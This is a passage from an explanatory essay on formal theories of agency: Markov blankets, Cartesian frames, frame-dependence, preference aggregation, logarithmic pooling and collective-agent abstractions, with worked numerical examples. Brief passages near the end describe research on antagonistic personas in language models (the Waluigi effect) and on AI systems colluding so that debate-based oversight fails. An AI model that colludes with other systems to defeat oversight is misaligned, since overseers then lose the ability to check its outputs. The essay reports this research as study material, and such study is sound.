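Critics of the free energy literature also argue that it treats a feature of a statistical model as evidence of a real boundary in the world. A blanket is part of a model, and its members depend on which variables the modeller included. One reply is that a blanket can correspond to a physical boundary, but only when the model meets certain conditions, such as representing how things are arranged in space. This reply accepts much of the criticism, since we need reasons to trust the model before we can trust the boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar position. It treats blankets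 as a way of redescribing a living system whose agency depends on other things, including how the system organises and controls itself.

### Critch's directed version

Andrew Critch adds direction and approximation to the idea. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he calls the kind of boundary he has in mind an approximate directed Markov blanket. The world at time *t* has four parts:

- *V*ₜ, the "viscera", or inside
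- *A*ₜ, the active part of the boundary, which carries influence outwards
- *P*ₜ, the passive part of the boundary, which carries influence inwards
- *E*ₜ, the environment

For a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside and the active part only through the passive part, and the inside affects the environment and the passive part only through the active part. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks with mutual information, which is how much learning one thing tells us about another. Leakage inwards over one step is

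I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Leakage inwards is the information that the environment's present state would add about the agent's next state if we already knew the agent's present state, including both parts of its boundary. Leakage outwards has the same form with the two sides exchanged.

Suppose a woman in a closed room receives news only through a letterbox. A guard outside tosses a fair coin, and no letter mentions the result. If she can only guess the result at random, no information about the coin leaks in. If she hears enough through the wall to be right three times in four, the leak is about 0.19 bits, and if she always knows, it is 1 bit.

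Critch also requires the boundary and the inside to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement in existence. This excludes the puddle, which does nothing to preserve its edge. But then we need to know what counts as a decision-making process, which is close to the question we wanted the blanket to help us answer.

The measure also depends on which histories we consider likely. Suppose a house has paper walls and stands where it never rains. Rain gives us no information about the inside of this house, so the measured leakage is zero, even though water from a hose would get through the walls. This is a reason to base boundaries on interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, rather than only on what normally happens.

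Moving objects cause another difficulty. Suppose the variables describe small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. A region on the left is inside the grasshopper in one history and outside it in the other, so no fixed set of regions forms its boundary in both. Defenders of blankets reply that the variables need not be fixed regions. Using "the state of the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is" would help, but to define that variable we must already know which parts of the world are the grasshopper. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant leaves open whether an object in his model is a place that lasts through time or a place at one moment.

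The larger difference between a blanket and a frame is that only a blanket depends on probabilities. In Garrabrant's example of three switches, the agent determines whether the first two match, and the environment sets the first and third. If the switches are independent and the second is on only 10 per cent of the time, the first two match with probability 0.1 when the first is on and 0.9 when it is off. The agent is then far from statistically independent of its environment, although the frame has not changed.

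In his reply under *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch claims that the social boundaries he wants to include can often be Markov blankets in a more abstract space. He suggests calling a division into objects a "partition" and a division into independent choices a "factorization". If he is right, blankets can cover more than Garrabrant's physical boundaries, but only after someone has chosen the abstract variables.

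Blankets are also hard to find in practice. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, considers this approach a promising way to measure agency, but finds it hard to apply to any but the simplest agents and environments.

### Is agency relative to a reference frame?

Causal models and Markov blankets both require the modeller to choose variables. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta make a more general claim. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. This is not a Cartesian frame. It is a collection of four commitments, one for each property that they take an agent to need:

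| property | what the reference frame has to supply |
|---|---|
| a boundary | what is inside the system |
| being the source of its own actions | a reference object, such as a set of causal variables |
| a goal | a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones |
| adaptivity | which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

They argue that each commitment is arbitrary, so whether the system is an agent is relative too.

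Abel and colleagues' argument about boundaries cites a person with a stick, an example from Niels Bohr, and Jiang's result that an agent's optimal policy can change with the boundary. Both show that we can reasonably draw the boundary in more than one place. But a person with a stick and the same person without it are both agents. Showing that agency itself is relative would require different verdicts about the same system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that choosing a boundary may amount to choosing which system to discuss, and say that their argument does not depend on boundaries alone.

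For the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. They rely on Kenton and colleagues to claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another rules it out. The thermometer example does not establish this, because all three models contain an agent. The thermostat model with only *T* and *D* has no agent, but only because it leaves out everything the thermostat affects. We could reasonably say that this model fails to detect the agent, not that it shows there isn't one. The test Kenton and colleagues use is also slightly different, because it checks whether a system adapts to the consequences of its actions. A bird could start its own movements without adapting them to anything.

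The argument about goals is stronger, because some goal fits any behaviour. We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing that. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is better than any other. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gets the same result in mechanised causal models. If utility is constant, every variable counts as an agent that maximises it.

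Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other rules. This excludes the rock and the broken thermostat, but not every empty goal. Suppose a rewired heater vibrates more and loosens a wire in the thermostat, which then behaves differently. With a constant utility, the damaged thermostat meets the definition, because its behaviour changes and every behaviour has the same utility.

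We do need a further principle to identify meaningful goals, as Abel and colleagues claim, but the choice of principle need not be arbitrary. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. If a mouse goes right, towards some cheese, it might want the cheese, prefer the right-hand square or want nothing. If we then move the cheese and the mouse follows it, wanting cheese is the best of the three explanations. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". Experiments can give us reasons to prefer some goals to others, even if they don't always single one out.

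Adaptivity is relative in a more ordinary way, because "adaptive" can mean different things. A working thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if its rule has to change, because it always gives the same output for the same temperature. People who agree on which changes count will also agree about the thermostat, so a precise definition would resolve the disagreement. Kenton and colleagues define an adaptive system as one whose rule changes when the effects of its actions change.

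*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* presents a philosophical argument and leaves a precise definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof of its main claim, to later work. A proof would have to find, for a given system, one combination of commitments under which the system has all four properties and another under which it lacks at least one. Showing that each property can vary on its own would not be enough, because the four commitments may constrain one another. For example, drawing a boundary around the thermostat also limits which causal variables make sense. A rock might lack at least one of the properties under every combination that anyone would defend, and its lack of agency would then not be relative in any interesting sense.

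Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) define a variable as an agent only relative to a particular utility and a particular standard of rationality, such as always choosing a best response. This makes two of the modeller's commitments explicit, so others can inspect and change them, but it does not prove Abel and colleagues' claim.

Not everyone accepts that an observer has to supply these commitments. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) develops the view that an agent determines its own goals, and considers systems that determine their own boundaries. On this view, a modeller should discover the boundary and the goals rather than choose them. But the proposal explains how an agent initiates actions through laws that apply to it only at a coarse level of description, so we would still need a reason to think that this level is right and not just convenient.

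Abel and colleagues also leave open how to choose a reference frame. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and suggest developing it into a rule that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power. But different people need to predict different things. An engineer about to rewire a heating unit needs to know that the thermostat will not adapt. A rival company that wants to predict next year's thermostats should count the designers as part of the system, because they will adapt.

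## Treating several agents as one

If we count a thermostat and its designers as one system, we treat several things as a single agent. People do the same when they say that a country wants something or that a company has a new strategy. To justify this, we could ask what the members could do together, whether they gain from combining, or whether a model with a single agent predicts their behaviour. These tests can give different results for the same group.

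### What either could do and what both could do

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a supervisor who can take over a mining robot or a drilling robot. She picks a robot and then its action, while the other robot carries on by itself. Her frame is the sum of the two robots' frames, so if the mining robot has three options and the drilling robot has two, she has 3 + 2 = 5 options.

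Let the first robot's frame be *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and the second's be *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆). Their sum is

*C* ⊕ *D* = (*A* ⊔ *B*, *E* × *F*, ⋄)

where *A* ⊔ *B* lists all the options of both robots. Each column is a pair (*e*, *f*), with one environment for each robot. If the supervisor picks an option *a* from *A*, the result is *a* · *e*, and if she picks *b* from *B*, it is *b* ⋆ *f*.

If the supervisor controls both robots at once, she has 3 × 2 = 6 options. Her frame is then the tensor of the two robots' frames, and its agent can do whatever both could do together:

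*C* ⊗ *D* = (*A* × *B*, hom(*C*, *D*\*), ⋄)

Here *D*\* is the dual of *D*, and hom(*C*, *D*\*) is the set of morphisms from *C* to *D*\*. The columns are morphisms because each robot is part of the other's environment. A column (*g*, *h*) specifies which environment the second robot faces when the first picks *a*, namely *g*(*a*), and which environment the first faces when the second picks *b*, namely *h*(*b*). Both robots' tables must then give the same world:

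*a* · *h*(*b*) = *b* ⋆ *g*(*a*)

To illustrate, take Nina and Tom, who each write one digit of a two-digit binary number without seeing the other's. If Nina writes *a* and Tom writes *b*, Nina's table gives the number with the digits *a* and *h*(*b*), and Tom's table gives the number with the digits *g*(*a*) and *b*. These numbers are equal for every choice only if *g*(*a*) = *a* and *h*(*b*) = *b*. There is therefore just one morphism, and the tensor has four rows and one column:

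| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| Nina writes 0, Tom writes 0 | 00 |
| Nina writes 0, Tom writes 1 | 01 |
| Nina writes 1, Tom writes 0 | 10 |
| Nina writes 1, Tom writes 1 | 11 |

This is the team's table that we earlier split into Nina and Tom, so the tensor puts the team back together.

Some pairs of agents have no morphism between them, so their tensor has no columns. For example, suppose that in one person's table she alone decides whether a light is on, and in another person's table he alone decides. If she picks "on" and he picks "off", no world fits both tables. Each table is a valid frame, but the two people cannot both be free to act as their tables describe.

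### Environments that do not belong

The sum can include environments that make no sense. Suppose both robots work at the same site, where the weather is wet or dry. Each robot's table has two columns, so the supervisor's table has 2 × 2 = 4 columns. One is "wet if she takes over the mining robot, dry if she takes over the drilling robot", and another is the reverse. The weather does not depend on which robot she picks, so these two columns are spurious.

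Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, gives an example with two players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. We can split Alice into one agent who has committed to cooperating and another who has committed to defecting. We would expect the sum of the two to be the original Alice, but it has two extra columns. The entries are Alice's utilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
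|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alice defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob cannot see Alice's move, so the last two columns are spurious. They also affect what Alice should do. Defecting is better by 1 in each of the first two columns, but if Bob copies her, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so defecting no longer dominates. The extra columns do not change what Alice can ensure, because each row still contains the same worlds as before.

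A sub-sum is a sum with some columns deleted, where each agent's rows, taken alone, must still be equivalent to that agent's original table, ignoring duplicates. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose which of Alice's four columns to keep. Seven meet the condition, namely those where 0, 1, 2 and 3 all still appear.

One of the seven is Alice's ordinary table, with the first two columns. Another contains only the last two, so Bob always responds to what Alice does. The condition therefore stops us from deleting too much, but it does not identify the spurious columns. Garrabrant points out that the full sum would be correct if Bob could see Alice's move.

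Tensors can have spurious columns too. In another of his examples, two players each have a button that destroys the Earth. The worlds record only whether the Earth survives:

| | nobody else interferes | the Earth is destroyed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| both press | destroyed | destroyed |
| only the first presses | destroyed | destroyed |
| only the second presses | destroyed | destroyed |
| neither presses | survives | destroyed |

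The second column is spurious if there are only two players, but would be correct if a third person also had a button. It appears because each player's table is consistent with someone else having pressed, and the destroyed Earth doesn't show who did. If the worlds included who had pressed, the tensor would have a single column, as it does for Nina and Tom.

A sub-tensor deletes columns under a similar condition, which is that we can still recover each player's original table by moving the other player into the environment. Here we can delete the second column but not the first, because each player's table includes a world where the Earth survives.

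Both agents are subagents of any sub-sum or sub-tensor they form. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, the next post in the sequence, defines the two kinds of subagent by reversing this relationship. *C* is an additive subagent of *D* if *D* is a sub-sum of *C* and some other agent, and a multiplicative subagent if *D* is a sub-tensor of *C* and some other agent, ignoring duplicates.

Having a tensor is a very weak test of whether several agents form one. For example, two strangers who vote in different elections have a tensor whose agent can choose both votes. The tensor describes what they could do if they acted together.

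### What the group wants

People usually expect a group agent to have aims as well as options. The best-known result about combining aims is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. To see the difficulty, suppose three friends are choosing a dessert:

| | first choice | second choice | third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | cake | pie | fruit |
| Ben | pie | fruit | cake |
| Cara | fruit | cake | pie |

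Two of three friends prefer cake to pie, two prefer pie to fruit, and two prefer fruit to cake. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that the group prefers one alternative to another whenever every member does, and that its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the members rank those two. Then the rule must make one member a dictator.

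Garrabrant and colleagues describe two differences between Arrow's theorem and their theory of frames. Arrow's theorem is about combining preferences, while frames combine actions. In Arrow's theorem, the individuals and the group also choose from the same alternatives, whereas a group in the theory of frames can have options that no member has. For example, Nina can write a 0 or a 1, but only the team can choose 11.

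They think this could help us study the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Some philosophers have tested the thesis by asking whether learning strategies that work for a person alone also work in a group. In that research, the group itself makes no choices, and it counts as rational if all its members succeed. Frames let us treat the group as an agent with its own options and judge it by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximises expected utility.

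The prisoner's dilemma illustrates how this might work. Suppose Bob's utilities mirror Alice's, and the group's utility is the sum of theirs. The group gets 2 + 2 = 4 if both cooperate, 3 + 0 = 3 if one of them defects, and 1 + 1 = 2 if both do. Alice and Bob each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational individuals choose the worst of the group's four options.

However, we had to decide what the group's utility was. Adding the two numbers assumes that a unit of utility for Alice counts the same as a unit for Bob, which we can't learn from rankings alone. Frames make it easier to describe what the group could do, but judging whether it chose well still requires combining its members' preferences, which Arrow showed to be hard.

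### Combining agents as probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid Arrow's problem by giving every agent numerical utilities on a common scale. They represent each agent *i* as a probability distribution *P*ᵢ over outcomes. *P*ᵢ(*o*) represents how strongly the agent both expects and favours outcome *o*, and the agent's utility for that outcome is log *P*ᵢ(*o*). They choose the logarithm because developers train language models to give high log-probability to the training text.

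To combine agents, they give each a weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted sum of the utilities. Turning this sum back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A neural network also combines probabilities this way when it adds up scores from several components and converts the total into probabilities. The more familiar linear pool averages the probabilities instead.

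An agent gains from joining if its expected utility under the pool is higher than under its own distribution:

Δᵢ = E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] − E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ]

The group counts as a unanimous composition if no member has a negative Δᵢ, and as a strict one if every member gains.

To illustrate, suppose two parts of a person's mind have different views about how she should spend the evening. We give them equal weight:

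| | stays in | sees a film | goes to a concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| first part | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| second part | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the logarithmic pool, we take the square root of the product in each column, which gives 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03. We then divide each by their sum, 0.96.

Using natural logarithms, the first part's expected utility under its own distribution is

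0.90 × log 0.90 + 0.09 × log 0.09 + 0.01 × log 0.01 ≈ −0.358

It rises to about −0.318 under the logarithmic pool and falls to about −0.445 under the linear pool. The second part gets the same three values because its probabilities are the first part's with the film and the concert swapped. Both parts therefore gain from logarithmic pooling, which makes their shared favourite more likely, and lose from linear pooling.

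### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that strict unanimous compositions exist whenever there are at least three outcomes. Such compositions are impossible with two outcomes. Suppose two agents give the first outcome the probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, with *x*₁ larger. The pool's probability lies between these, so the pool makes the first outcome less likely than the first agent does. The first agent therefore loses if it favours that outcome, which it does when *x*₁ is above one half. If *x*₁ is at most one half, then *x*₂ is below one half and the second agent favours the second outcome. The pool makes that outcome less likely than the second agent does, so the second agent loses.

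The number of outcomes depends on how much detail we include. In the example, suppose we record only whether the person stays in or goes out. Both parts and the pool then have the probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, so the gain we found in the more detailed description disappears.

With linear pooling, members cannot all gain, however many outcomes there are. The reason is that

Δᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

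H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. A linear pool is at least as spread out as its members on average. The weighted average of the Δᵢ therefore can't be above zero, so if one member gains, another loses. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one member at random as dictator, which can be very bad for the members not picked.

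Logarithmic pooling does not guarantee a gain either, because for some sets of agents no choice of positive weights makes every member better off. Agents that differ only slightly from the pool cannot all gain, so we can't produce a strict composition just by making near-copies of one agent.

These results depend on an unusual measure of welfare, under which an agent always does best when its most probable outcome becomes certain. For example, if the person were certain to stay in, the first part's expected utility would be log 0.90, or about −0.105, which is better than under its own distribution or either pool. This measure makes sense if the probabilities represent goals, but less sense if they represent beliefs, because someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain need not want rain to be certain.

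### Parts that disagree with the group

An agent can have parts. If the agent gains by joining a group, one of its parts might still lose, even if that part gains by belonging to the agent. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility, and we can extend the example to see how it happens.

Suppose the first part of the person's mind is itself a logarithmic pool of two smaller parts with equal weight. One of them, the cinema-goer, gives staying in 0.80, the film 0.1999 and the concert only 0.0001. The other gives staying in about 0.493, the film about 0.020 and the concert about 0.487. Pooling these two gives back 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The cinema-goer's expected utility is:

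| outcome distribution | cinema-goer's expected utility |
|---|---|
| its own | −0.501 |
| its parent's | −0.438 |
| the whole group's | −0.547 |

The cinema-goer gains by belonging to its parent, and its parent gains by joining the group, but the cinema-goer does worse in the group than alone. The group gives the concert a probability of 0.03125, about three times the parent's 0.01. The parent still gains because staying in also becomes more likely. The cinema-goer gives the concert almost no probability, so the same change harms it much more. An agent aligned with its parent is therefore not guaranteed to be aligned with every group the parent joins.

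Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect" in language models, where eliciting a benevolent persona also strengthens an antagonistic one. Similarly, in the concert example, if the parent's distribution stays fixed, a part that almost rules out the concert must have a counterpart that favours it. Lee and colleagues also prove that, in their model, bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. The proof concerns small changes, and how far it applies to a real language model depends on whether the model's personas combine as the theory assumes.

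### A group that behaves like one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of the group, correctly predicts how the group responds to changes. Their definition doesn't depend on the members' welfare or on what the members think of each other. They developed it partly because they worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of the systems has.

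They begin with a causal game, which is a causal model where some variables are decisions and others represent chance events or utilities. They use the mechanised version, which also represents the rule behind each variable. The simpler model needs three translations:

- an alignment, which assigns a separate group of detailed variables to each variable in the simpler model
- a value mapping τ, which turns the detailed values into simpler ones
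- an intervention mapping ω, which turns changes to the detailed rules into changes to the simpler ones

The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that ω can translate,

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*))

where *V* stands for the detailed variables and *V*\* for the simpler ones. On the left, we make the change in the detailed model and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the change and then make it in the simpler model. This resembles the adjointness condition for morphisms between frames, which also requires two routes to give the same answer. If the detailed model has several possible equilibria, the simpler model must have all the corresponding ones and no others.

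Agents can share a goal and still fail this test. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues that fits Nina and Tom, both players get 1 if they write 00, 2 if they write 11 and nothing otherwise. If each player responds as well as possible to the other's digit, both 11 and 00 are equilibria, because neither player can improve on 00 alone. A single agent who chose both digits would always write 11. The single-agent model therefore leaves out the 00 equilibrium, so the pair is not a collective agent.

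The result changes if each player chooses as though the other will adapt. Nina then compares the best number she can reach by writing 0, which is 00, with the best she can reach by writing 1, which is 11. She writes 1, and Tom reasons the same way and also writes 1. The pair now behaves exactly like a single agent, so whether two people form a collective agent can depend on how each reasons.

### The actor and the critic

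Actor-critic algorithms, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, have two components. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and so the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurate that prediction is. Neither component is trying to maximise the real reward, though the whole system seems to be.

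Kenton and colleagues suggested that we could describe the pair as one agent, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is a valid abstraction. In their model, there are two actions and two states. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of a reward in each state, and let *s*ₐ be the probability that action *a* leads to state 1. The critic's best prediction for action *a* is

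(1 − *s*ₐ) × *r*₀ + *s*ₐ × *r*₁

The prediction for each action is its expected reward. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, as a single agent maximising reward would.

Suppose, for example, that *r*₀ = 0.1 and *r*₁ = 0.9, and that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The critic predicts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks action 0. The model with one agent predicts both choices.

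A standard test for single agents, applied to the actor and the critic separately, implies that neither has an incentive to influence the state. When the two are treated as one agent, that agent does have this incentive, because its reward depends on the state.

The abstraction assumes that the critic has learned to predict perfectly. If we swap the rewards and observe the actor before the critic has learned the new ones, the actor still picks action 1, while the single-agent model predicts action 0. The single-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

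### Ruling out a collective agent

In some cases we can prove that a group does not form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues consider low-level variables whose rules never change, whatever happens to the other rules. An installed thermostat is one example, since it keeps the same rule even if someone reverses the heating unit. They prove that a variable in the simpler model is not a non-trivial agent if

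1. every low-level variable that it represents has a fixed rule, and
2. the simpler description of its inputs loses no information.

The theorem also requires that each possible change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. A non-trivial agent, by definition, behaves differently in at least two settings of the other rules. The argument is that if every member responds to its inputs in the same way whatever the other rules are, then the group does too, so it cannot be a non-trivial agent.

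The second condition is necessary because losing detail can make a fixed rule appear to change. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees, but we record only whether the room is below 25. In mild weather, perhaps half the readings below 25 are also below 20, so the heating is on for half of them. In cold weather, it might be on for 90 per cent of them. The thermostat's rule is the same, but in the coarse description its response to "below 25" seems to have adapted to the weather.

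Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could eventually help with AI safety methods that rely on two systems arguing against each other. Such methods can fail if the two systems collude and in effect form a single agent. But the theorem applies only to members with fixed rules, and the groups people worry about usually contain members that adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the theorem as a first example and hope for a more complete theory.

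### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on its level of pollution, *q*. Citizen *i* has the utility

*a*ᵢ*q* − *b*ᵢ*q*² − *d*ᵢ*Q*²

where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries. The first two terms describe what the citizen gets from pollution at home, which eventually starts to fall as pollution rises. The last describes the harm from the total. The researchers then change the citizens' preferences by lowering *a*ᵢ, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate how the votes change.

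The simpler model has five agents instead of 1,000. Each country has a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², and chooses its best response to the others:

*q* = *A* / 2*B* − (*D* / *B*) × *Q*

The researchers estimate *D*/*B* for each country by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing how that country's pollution responds to the total. They then train a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict changes in *A*/*B* from changes in the citizens' preferences, and test it on 500 other sets.

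They compare three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Median voting uses the median of the citizens' votes. The third method picks one citizen at random as dictator. The baseline always predicts the result that the votes would give if nobody's preferences had changed, averaged over possible dictators in the third case. The errors are mean absolute errors in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries:

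| | VCG | median | random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| error with five agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| improvement over the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The VCG result is the least surprising because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simpler model assumes for a country. The five-agent model is therefore correct by construction, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from estimating it. Median voting is a better test because a country's median vote need not behave like the choice of an agent with this utility. The low error suggests that it nearly does.

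The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Once we know who rules each country, the countries behave like five agents, because each dictator has a utility of the assumed form. The network isn't given the dictators' identities, so it has to fit one utility to a country whose aims depend on a random draw. Its failure shows that this model can't predict the country, but not that the country lacks an agent after the draw.

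The simulation is a proof of concept, and its data are artificial. The researchers chose the ranges of the citizens' preferences by hand and gave citizens and countries the same form of utility. They also assumed that changing the citizens' preferences affects only *A*/*B*, which is true for VCG voting but only a guess for the other methods. The baseline is weak because it doesn't account for any change in preferences. The researchers didn't test a network that predicts pollution directly, which might do just as well, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from treating countries as agents.

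Anything counts as an agent if its utility can be constant. The simulation avoids this problem because it uses a utility that makes specific predictions, which could have been wrong. Anyone who claims to have found a collective agent elsewhere would also need to say what that agent wants and which changes the claim covers.

### Testing one pair in three ways

We can compare the three tests by applying them to two cases involving Nina and Tom. In the first, both prefer 11 to 00, and 00 to the other two numbers, as in the example with two equilibria. In the second, Nina wants the digits to match and Tom wants them to differ.

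| | shared goal | opposite goals |
|---|---|---|
| options | one team with four options | one team with four options |
| logarithmic pooling | neither gains or loses | at least one loses |
| prediction | one agent only if each expects the other to adapt | one agent only with a constant utility |

The tensor is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on what they want. In the first case, suppose Nina and Tom have the same distribution over the four numbers. Their pool is then that same distribution, so combining changes nothing. People with identical goals therefore can't form a strict composition, which is odd because they might seem to be the clearest example of a group agent. In the second case, we can describe the outcomes as just "match" and "differ". Since there are only two outcomes and the players favour different ones, at least one of them must lose.

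For the prediction test in the second case, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose a digit at random with equal probabilities, which makes all four numbers equally likely. A single agent would be willing to choose at random among all four only if it valued them equally, but then its utility would be constant and couldn't be used to predict anything.

The right test depends on why we want to treat the group as one agent. If we need to know the most that Nina and Tom could achieve together, or the worst they could do, the tensor is enough, and it is safer not to assume that their present disagreement will last. If we want to know whether they would choose to stay together, their welfare matters, although the logarithm of a probability may be a poor measure of it for people. To predict what they will write after someone changes the payoffs, we need the third test, and we must also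 find out how each reasons about the other.
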